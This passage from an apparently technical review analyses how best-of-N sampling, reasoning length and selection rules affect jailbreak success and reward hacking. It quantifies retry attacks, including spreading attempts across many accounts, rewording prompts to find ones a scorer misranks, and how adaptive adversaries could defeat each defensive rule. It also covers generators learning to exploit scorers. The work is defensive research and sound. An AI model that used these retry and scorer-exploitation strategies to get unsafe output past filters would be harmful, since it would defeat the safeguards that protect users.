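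On a balanced selection from this set, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier was correct on as few as 45 per cent of one model's responses to unmodified harmful requests. For another model, it was correct on 58 per cent. Even when several judges agreed, they were not reliably right. These were difficult cases, so the classifier is probably more accurate on ordinary responses. But safety hacking also involves difficult cases, since Llama Guard must pass a response that the HarmBench classifier flags.

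Some of the measured contamination may therefore be disagreement about which responses count as unsafe. In a separate comparison, *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) found that Llama Guard and a second judge agreed on 361 of 400 responses. The second judge flagged 13 of the 338 responses that Llama Guard called safe. Llama Guard flagged the other 62, and the second judge called 26 of them safe. The 9.1 per cent starting rate in Wachi and colleagues' experiment could include many similar disagreements.

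The difference between the rankers is more robust, because the same labels apply to both. Mistakes by the HarmBench classifier that are unrelated to the rankers' preferences would obscure the difference, not create it. But if the classifier tends to flag detailed, cooperative answers even when they are harmless, and Beaver tends to reward the same style, the measured increase with Beaver would overstate the increase in real harm. People would have to label the selected responses to find out how much of the increase is real.

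### Independent samples and fixed prompts

The theory applies only when the system draws complete outputs independently and selects one at the end. An output can be an AI agent's entire sequence of actions, provided the system produces several such sequences independently before choosing. The theory doesn't cover beam search or tree search. Wachi and colleagues suspect that these searches could amplify filter errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

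The experiment used one small generator, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models with different training. It also held each prompt fixed and counted one returned answer per attempt, whereas a real user can try again after a refusal.

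## A user who can try again

A refusal costs the user very little if the system accepts another message. The user can reword the request or simply send it again, since the system draws new samples each time. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of returning a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

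$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance of harm per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Halving the chance that each attempt succeeds, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, helps against a user who tries 100 times but hardly at all against one who tries 1,000 times. The user needs about twice as many attempts to have the same chance of success, which is a small obstacle if a program sends the messages. Several groups have found that repeated attempts raise success rates, including Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

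### Requests that never succeed

The formula describes a single request. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked it on 159 harmful requests and found that each one followed it. For most models, the average success rate over all the requests rose much more slowly with more attempts, because requests differ in p. The easy ones succeed early, and the rest have a p at or near zero. In each row below, 1 per cent of first attempts succeed on average.

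| How p varies between requests | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Mostly very small, sometimes several per cent | 1% | 43% | 78% |
| 10% for one request in ten, 0 for the others | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The middle row uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5. Feng and colleagues model p with this family of curves. In their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where α is the first parameter. With α = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. By fitting the curve to 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

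When some requests never succeed, it matters how a designer lowers the average. In the last row, halving p for the vulnerable requests still leaves 9.9 per cent of all requests successful after 100 attempts. Making half of the vulnerable requests impossible lowers the figure to 5 per cent, however often the user tries. But it is hard to confirm that a request is impossible, because one with p = 1 per cent would fail 100 times in a row 37 per cent of the time.

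Treating the attempts as independent is also a simplification. A user who learns from each refusal can raise p from one attempt to the next, and the formula then understates the risk.

### The designer's samples against the user's attempts

With best-of-N, p depends on N. A larger N makes the system more likely to generate a safe answer, but also more likely to generate an unsafe one that the scorer wrongly scores highly. Which effect is larger depends on how the scorer ranks outputs, as three extreme scorers show. Suppose that 10 per cent of the generator's outputs for a prompt are unsafe and that the system always returns the highest-scoring output it samples.

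| Scorer's ranking on this prompt | Harm per attempt, N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every safe output above every unsafe one | 10% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| Random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Every unsafe output above every safe one | 10% | 34% | 81% |

In the first case, an attempt succeeds only if all N samples are unsafe, so each extra sample multiplies the number of attempts the user needs by ten. In the last case, one unsafe sample is enough. The chance of harm after k attempts is then 1 − 0.9^(Nk), so the designer's samples act as extra attempts for the user. With N = 16, ten attempts give the user 160 draws.

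Real scorers fall between these extremes. If g(u) is the unsafe share of outputs at score rank u, the same averaging that gave expected quality earlier gives the harm per attempt:

$$p(N)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

A few extra samples can lower p while many more raise it, as with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scorer puts almost all the unsafe outputs in the bottom 20 per cent, but the top 0.1 per cent are also unsafe.

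| N | Harm per attempt | Harm in 10 attempts | Harm in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 35% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.53% | 5.2% | 41% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

The best N is 5 however often the user tries, because the chance of harm over k attempts always rises with p. Even at N = 5, a user who tries 100 times has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With a scorer that makes a tenth as many errors at the top, the best N would be 6 and this chance would fall to about 6 per cent.

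Wachi and colleagues observed both directions on fixed prompts, and which one prevailed depended on the ranker. A user who rewords a request can also look for a prompt on which the scorer ranks unsafe outputs highly. A designer who tunes N on a fixed set of prompts may therefore choose too large a value, though this is an inference.

### Letting the model reason for longer

A designer can also use more computation by letting a reasoning model write out more of its working before it answers. The system still produces a single answer, so no scorer chooses among several. Results about longer reasoning therefore provide little evidence about whether a larger N is safer.

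The best-known study, OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), varied the reasoning effort of two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a misleading message inserted, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. More reasoning also helped against a fixed collection of known attacks on the models' safety rules. It did little against a program that could revise a harmful request up to 25 times. The program usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since many of the revised requests asked for information that the models' rules arguably allowed.

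They also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its rules, without telling them the model's level of effort. Successful attacks took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five levels and 22.6 at the highest, with the middle three between 15.6 and 16.8. If the attempts were independent, p would have fallen from about 9 to 4.4 per cent, and the chance of success within 10 attempts from 61 to 36 per cent. The chance within 100 attempts would still be 99 per cent at the highest level. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

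In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with reasoning limits of 100 to 16,000 tokens. At the lowest limit, QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in its input about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent at the highest. Longer reasoning made little difference for directly harmful requests. One model refused about 70 per cent of them at every limit.

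The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the written reasoning instead of the final answer. On harmful requests, the share of safe results fell by 20 to 40 per cent as the reasoning got longer. They explain this with the same formula as for repeated attempts. If each token has at least some small chance of revealing something harmful, a longer text is more likely to do so. A system that shows users its reasoning therefore gives them more text in which to find harmful details, even if the final answer is a refusal.

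Studies from 2026 disagree about harmful requests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compared four open models with and without reasoning, drawing 32 answers per prompt in each mode. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same on 70 to 97 per cent of prompts. Where it changed, three models tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both. The model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning largely predicted the outcome, which suggests that much of the later reasoning continued a decision rather than reconsidering it.

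By contrast, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that GPT-oss-120b responded safely 27.0 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6 at medium and 80.4 at high. The model had to combine pieces of a long text to recognize the harmful purpose, which may be why reasoning helped so much more in these tests. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that attacks reduced safety 20 to 45 per cent more in models' thinking modes. It compared modes rather than lengths of reasoning, so it doesn't directly contradict a benefit from higher effort.

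Training may explain some of the disagreement. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made a model robust to similar attacks. They tested this with altered images and spent the extra computation on repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt. Five repetitions raised the average number of steps an attack needed from 25 to 63 for a model with extensive protective training, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for an ordinary one. Whether this holds for harmful text requests is an open question.

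### Selection by a safety scorer

*Saffron-1*, by Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), is more relevant to the question of N because its methods use a scorer to select among outputs. The generator was Llama 3 8B, and the scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier. Qiu and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation and measured how often one fixed type of attack produced a harmful answer on two sets of prompts.

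| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Selection reduced harm in every case. This fits the analysis above, since a safety classifier, unlike a ranker trained only on helpfulness, should usually rank safe outputs higher. The two ordinary tree searches did worse than best-of-N because they call the scorer at every step, which leaves less computation for exploring alternatives. Saffron-1 is a beam search whose scorer rates all possible next tokens in one call. Widening its search from 1 to 64 unfinished answers lowered the share of harmful answers on the second set from 82.7 to 33.6 per cent.

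However, a third of answers were still harmful at the greatest beam width. If each of 64 independent answers had an 82.7 per cent chance of being harmful, all of them would be harmful only about five times in a million. This comparison is rough, because paths in a beam search share their beginnings and prompts differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the remaining failures come more from the scorer's mistakes and from prompts with hardly any safe outputs than from having too few candidates.

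The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, so the test could miss harm that would appear later in a longer answer. The attack did not adapt to the defence, so a user who kept rewording requests might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### Limits on retries

A limit on attempts reduces k directly. With p = 0.5 per cent, a limit of 10 attempts keeps the chance of harm just below 5 per cent. With p = 1 per cent, the limit would have to be 5 to do the same. But a user with 20 accounts and 10 attempts on each has 200 attempts, and at p = 0.5 per cent the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. A limit doesn't stop someone who runs a downloaded model, and neither does selection, because that user can switch it off.

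*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should aim to make successful attacks take enough effort to deter attackers, not to prevent them altogether. A model that complies on the first attempt and one that first complies on the tenth both count as complete failures in a ten-attempt test, though the second takes ten times as many attempts to exploit. One difficulty with this aim is that an attacker will usually choose the method that needs the least computation. In the paper's measurements, moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion raised the computation needed for a 50 per cent success rate only 2.8-fold for that method, compared with 20-fold for the method that needs the most.

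Best-of-N can require more work from the designer than from the user. The user sends one message per attempt, while the designer has to generate and score N outputs. A larger N increases the average number of messages the user needs per success only if it lowers p, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

### Refusal as a fallback

If every output fails the filter, the system can return a fixed refusal, but this happens less often as N grows, as with abstentions. A designer could instead have the system refuse when the filter rejects a large enough share of the outputs. Extra samples would then provide evidence about the prompt.

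Suppose the filter rejects 60 per cent of outputs on a hostile prompt and 2 per cent on a harmless one. A system that refuses when at least 4 of 16 outputs fail would refuse the hostile prompt 99.9 per cent of the time and the harmless one 0.02 per cent of the time. But if the user found a wording for which the filter rejected only 10 per cent of outputs, the refusal rate would fall to 7 per cent. None of the studies above tests such a rule.

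Refusing more often can make a model less useful to ordinary users. Ri and colleagues measured this for defences that change a model's training or guide its reasoning. One defence lowered the model Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9 to 30.9 per cent, but raised its refusal of harmless prompts from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the defence would cause about 68 extra refusals of harmless requests for every harmful answer it prevented. The real number is probably lower, because tests of this kind often use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

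Retry limits add to this burden, since people whose harmless requests the system refuses will also want to try again. At a refusal rate of 6 per cent, a rule that locks an account after three refusals would shut out 58 per cent of people who sent 50 harmless prompts. At 44.6 per cent, it would shut out about 90 per cent of them within ten prompts. A delay that starts at one second and doubles after each refusal would be gentler on ordinary users. Three refusals would delay them by seven seconds in total, while 20 would delay a persistent attacker by 12 days per account.

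## Selection rules that limit the harm of a larger budget

In best-of-N, N determines both how many outputs the designer can choose from and how strongly the choice depends on the scorer. Most rules meant to stop a larger budget from doing harm separate the two. The designer draws as many outputs as the computing budget allows, and a second setting limits how far the scorer can favour any of them. The simplest proposal is to keep best-of-N unchanged and look for the N at which to stop.

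### Finding where to stop

HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, starts from a set of outputs that have both a score and a rating of their true quality. The ratings might come from a judge or reward model that is too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune replaces each score with its rank u, from 0 to 1, and writes r(u) for the true quality at that rank. It then finds the N at which a small increase would leave expected true quality unchanged:

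$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

For the earlier scorer that is wrong about its top 2 per cent, the solution is 6.55. This rounds to 7, the best N in the earlier table.

The equation gives a turning point, which may be a peak or a trough. In the earlier example of loss followed by gain, the solution is also 6.55, but N = 7 is the worst choice. A designer therefore has to check that quality rises before this point, falls after it, and has no other turning point.

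The ratings also have to include enough high-scoring outputs. If one output in a thousand is an exploit, a random set of 100 rated outputs contains no exploit about 90 per cent of the time. Calibrating on such a set could lead to raising N without limit.

### Choosing at random, weighted by score

Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the output's score. At λ = 0 all outputs are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the example about cooked chicken, soft best-of-N with λ = 1 returns the dangerous ten-day advice 63 per cent of the time and the best answer 28 per cent of the time. Expected true quality is 3.7, compared with 1 for best-of-4 and 4.75 for a uniformly random choice.

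HedgeTune can also set λ. Raising λ improves true quality as long as higher scores correlate with higher quality among the outputs the rule returns, so the best λ is where that correlation reaches zero. In the 2 per cent example, with ranks as scores and a very large N, the best λ is about 7.5 and expected quality is 0.73, slightly less than the 0.74 of best-of-7, but it does not collapse as N grows.

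Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a scorer they had deliberately made wrong about the outputs it rated highest. When the scorer was wrong about the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-N with the best λ produced outputs with about 10 per cent higher true quality than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws N at random. It closely approximates soft best-of-N with unlimited samples while using far fewer, but its one parameter also has a hacking threshold.

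### Rejection sampling with a cut-off

The rule that Huang and colleagues call inference-time pessimism limits selection more tightly. It has a setting β, and larger values make it more cautious. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the cut-off τ at which the average of max(0, (s − τ)/β) over these outputs is 1. This quantity is an output's weight, or how many times likelier the rule should make it than the generator did.
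3. Draw outputs one at a time and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could have.
4. Return the first accepted output. If N draws pass without one, return one further draw without checking it.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8, and weights rise from 0 at the cut-off to 10 at the top. The rule accepts one draw in ten on average. In the 2 per cent example, it returns an exploit 19 per cent of the time, and its expected quality is 0.745, about the same as best-of-7. With a budget of 100, best-of-N's expected quality would fall to 0.13.

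The rejection rule's weights rise linearly with the score, whereas those of soft best-of-N rise exponentially. This matters when a rare exploit scores far above everything else. Suppose one output in a thousand is an exploit that scores 1, and all the others score 0. With a very large N, soft best-of-N at λ = 7.5 returns the exploit 64 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the rejection rule at β = 0.02.

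With C and ε² as the coverage and average squared error defined earlier, Huang and colleagues prove that the rule's regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the regret added by too much caution, and the third is the regret added by too little. N does not appear in the bound, so once N is large enough for the procedure to work, increasing it further cannot weaken the guarantee. True quality may still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. Setting β near ε/√C brings regret within a constant factor of the lower limit for all rules, but designers rarely know ε or C.

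The next table compares the two rules at a budget of 8,192 draws, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator. It gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw.

| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, rejection | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

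The rejection rule's clearest gain over best-of-N is with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-N did harm. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error. The comparison also gives the rejection rule an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but fixed N at its maximum. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the rejection rule in these experiments, or did as well with fewer samples.

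### Sampling from the top share

A quantilizer samples at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the generator's output distribution. Any output is then at most 1/q times as likely as it would be from the generator alone, so expected harm can increase by at most a factor of 1/q, however wrong the scores are.

With q = 10 per cent, the factor is 10. If 0.1 per cent of the generator's outputs are harmful, the quantilizer returns a harmful one at most 1 per cent of the time. That worst case occurs when every harmful output is in the top tenth. If 20 per cent of the outputs are harmful, the same calculation gives 200 per cent, so it sets no limit. Harmful outputs could then fill the top tenth, and the quantilizer would always return one. Even without selection, 20 per cent of the returned outputs would be harmful.

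The variant of best-of-N that Sriraman and Block proposed in March 2026 has the same form as a quantilizer, although this comparison is an inference. Their rule draws N outputs, keeps the best N/M of them (rounded up) and returns one of these at random, so M corresponds to 1/q. If N is no larger than M, the rule is ordinary best-of-N.

| N, with M = 10 | Returned from | Expected score rank | Largest increase in any output's probability |
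|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Top 1 | 0.909 | 10 times |
| 100 | Top 10 | 0.946 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | Top 100 | 0.950 | 10 times |

Under the cap, extra samples locate the top tenth more precisely, which improves the score a little without adding risk. Best-of-100 would have an expected rank of 0.99 but could make a harmful output almost 100 times more likely. If one output in a thousand is an exploit that outscores everything else, the rule with M = 10 returns an exploit 1 per cent of the time for large N, less often than either soft best-of-N or the rejection rule.

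Sriraman and Block prove that regret in win rate has three parts. The first is proportional to M times the scorer's pairwise error. The second is the loss from never making an output more than M times as likely. The third is at most proportional to 1/N, and only this part changes with N, shrinking as N grows. They also construct cases in which the rejection rule does far worse than theirs on win rate, even with the best choice of β. The paper contains no experiments, and their rule still requires the designer to choose M. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a designer does not need protection against large N.

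### A penalty on unfamiliar answers

All the rules so far treat two outputs with the same score alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) instead lowers the score of an answer that looks unlike the generator's usual ones. It trains a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The predictions are accurate for familiar text and poor for unusual text, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score and then applies best-of-N as usual. Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no quality labels, and the method takes about as much extra computation as running the scorer again.

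The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and the OASST scorer. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) differed from its training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Scorer alone, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
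| Scorer with penalty, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, extra samples hurt results without the penalty and improved them with it. On the other two datasets, the penalty reduced the harm from extra samples, but ignoring the scorer worked better.

Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that lacked the required answer line. The penalty moved it to 996th place and moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. A wrong answer in the usual format might have looked familiar.

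A more accurate prediction network was slightly worse at selection. It also predicted the representations of unusual answers well, so its error was less useful for identifying them. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's also worked poorly. Its final accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for the main method in the same test.

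### Combining several scorers

Using several scorers also limits the effect of one scorer's mistakes. If an exploit has to fool all of them, and each is independently wrong on 2 per cent of outputs, two scorers reduce the exploit share to 0.04 per cent. By the earlier rule that true quality peaks near N = 1/√(exploit share), the best N rises from 7 to about 50. But if half of each scorer's exploits also fool every other scorer, the share cannot fall below 1 per cent and the best N cannot exceed about 10, however many scorers the designer adds.

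Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for this limit. In their model, each scorer compares a right answer with a wrong one, and its errors follow a bell curve. With m equally good scorers whose errors have correlation η, the combined accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right),$$

where σ is the spread of one scorer's errors relative to its average margin for the right answer, and Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. With σ = 1, a single scorer is right 84 per cent of the time. Ten independent ones are right 99.9 per cent of the time, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 91 per cent, and no number of them can exceed 92. The effect of correlation is the same as in Aksu's formula for majority votes.

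Their method, published in May 2026, uses language models as scorers. Each model rates an answer by the probability it assigns to the text, and the system takes a weighted sum of the models' ratings. They tuned the weights on 200 GSM8K problems with known answers and tested the method on 1,119 others. The table gives accuracy averaged over budgets of 20 to 200 samples. "Simple scoring" is the best result from any single model's rating or from the unweighted sum of the models' ratings.

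| Generator | One draw | Best-of-N, simple scoring | Best-of-N, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Tuning added one to three points for the three weaker generators and nothing for the strongest. For Gemma and Qwen2, Phi-3.5 got by far the largest weight, so much of the gain probably came from having a strong model rate a weak one's answers. The weights can also be negative. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions about images, an artificial scorer was wrong more often than a random guess, and the tuned system learned to prefer the answers that scorer rated poorly. This works only while the scorer keeps making the same mistakes.

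An ensemble changes which exploits a generator learns. Training against the combined score reinforces only exploits that work on the combination, so any that the scorers share should become more common. Shared exploits may already be common, given how often the judges in Iyengar's data made the same mistakes.

### A hostile generator or prompt

The limits on amplification are measured relative to the reference distribution. If training or a hostile prompt has already made exploits more common in that distribution, a rule that stays close to it will also return them more often. The next table raises the exploit share from 2 per cent to 20 per cent and keeps each rule's settings from the earlier example, with a large N for the last three rules.

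| Rule | Expected quality, 2% exploits | Expected quality, 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| One random output | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 7.5 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Rejection sampling, β = 0.02 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.75 | 0 |

Every rule now does worse than no selection. The last two return only exploits, because they choose from just the top fifth or tenth of scores, and exploits fill both ranges.

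For the combination of a safety filter and a ranker, Wachi and colleagues proved a general limit in August 2026. Let κ be the unsafe share of the outputs that pass the filter, before any ranking. Let C be the coverage of the selection rule, or how many times likelier than before the returned outputs are, on average. The probability P of returning an unsafe output then satisfies

$$|P-\kappa| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

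At C = 1 the rule chooses at random among the passing outputs, so P equals κ. If κ is 0.1 per cent, a rule with C = 2 returns an unsafe output at most 3.3 per cent of the time, and a rule with C = 10 at most 9.6 per cent. If κ is 20 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent at C = 2, and at C = 10 there is no limit. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top tenth also has C = 10, but when κ is 0.1 per cent its limit is 1 per cent, not 9.6. Its limit is lower because it caps how much more likely each output can become, whereas a limit on the average still allows a rule to make a few rare outputs much more likely.

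A hostile prompt can raise κ even when the filter's average error stays the same. Wachi and colleagues show that κ is at most the filter's average squared error divided by b²a, where b is the passing threshold and a is the share of outputs that pass. With a typical error of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95, κ is at most 1.3 per cent if 83 per cent of outputs pass, but could be as high as 22 per cent if only 5 per cent pass.

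One version of the rejection rule chooses only among responses the filter has passed. In tests with the Beaver ranker, which tended to favour unsafe responses, this version kept the unsafe rate closer to its starting level than best-of-N did. With Skywork, it did worse than best-of-N at N = 256, returning unsafe responses to 8.7 per cent of answered prompts compared with 6.8 per cent. Skywork usually ranked safe responses higher, so best-of-N benefited from following it closely. Any rule that limits the harm from a ranker's mistakes also limits the benefit of its correct judgements, so a designer cannot tell in advance whether the rule will help without knowing which kind of ranker is in use.

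The rules differ in what the designer must know and in how an adaptive adversary could defeat them. The last column is an inference from how each rule works.

| Rule | What the designer needs | What an adaptive adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune, for N or λ | True-quality ratings of typical outputs | Make exploits more common after calibration, so that the setting is too high |
| Rejection sampling | The scorer's average error and the target's coverage | Raise the error on a chosen prompt; the limit on amplification still holds |
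| Random choice from the top share | An estimate of how common harm is without selection | Raise that rate; the cap still holds |
| Penalty on unfamiliar answers | Prompts and ordinary outputs, without labels | Write exploits that look like ordinary answers |
| Weighted scorers | Labelled examples, 200 in the test | Find exploits that fool the combination |

The penalty depends especially on when its network is trained. A network trained on output from a generator that already exploits the scorer will register the exploits as familiar, while one trained on output from an earlier version may register them as unusual, at least until further training of the generator makes them resemble normal text. *From Curiosity to Caution* leaves hostile prompts to future work, and Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino did not test their rule against attempts to elicit harmful output. Wachi and colleagues tested hostile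 prompts, but only fixed ones that were not adapted to the rule.

Recalibrating on recent outputs would help HedgeTune and the weighted scorers, as regular correction helped Reddy and Karmakar's scorer, but new ratings have to arrive as fast as the adversary changes tactics. The cap on a top-share rule needs no updating and holds even against someone who knows the scorer perfectly, but it applies to each attempt separately. With q = 10 per cent and a base rate of 0.1 per cent, a user who sends the same request 100 times could have up to a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 10 per cent if the system returned a single random output each time.
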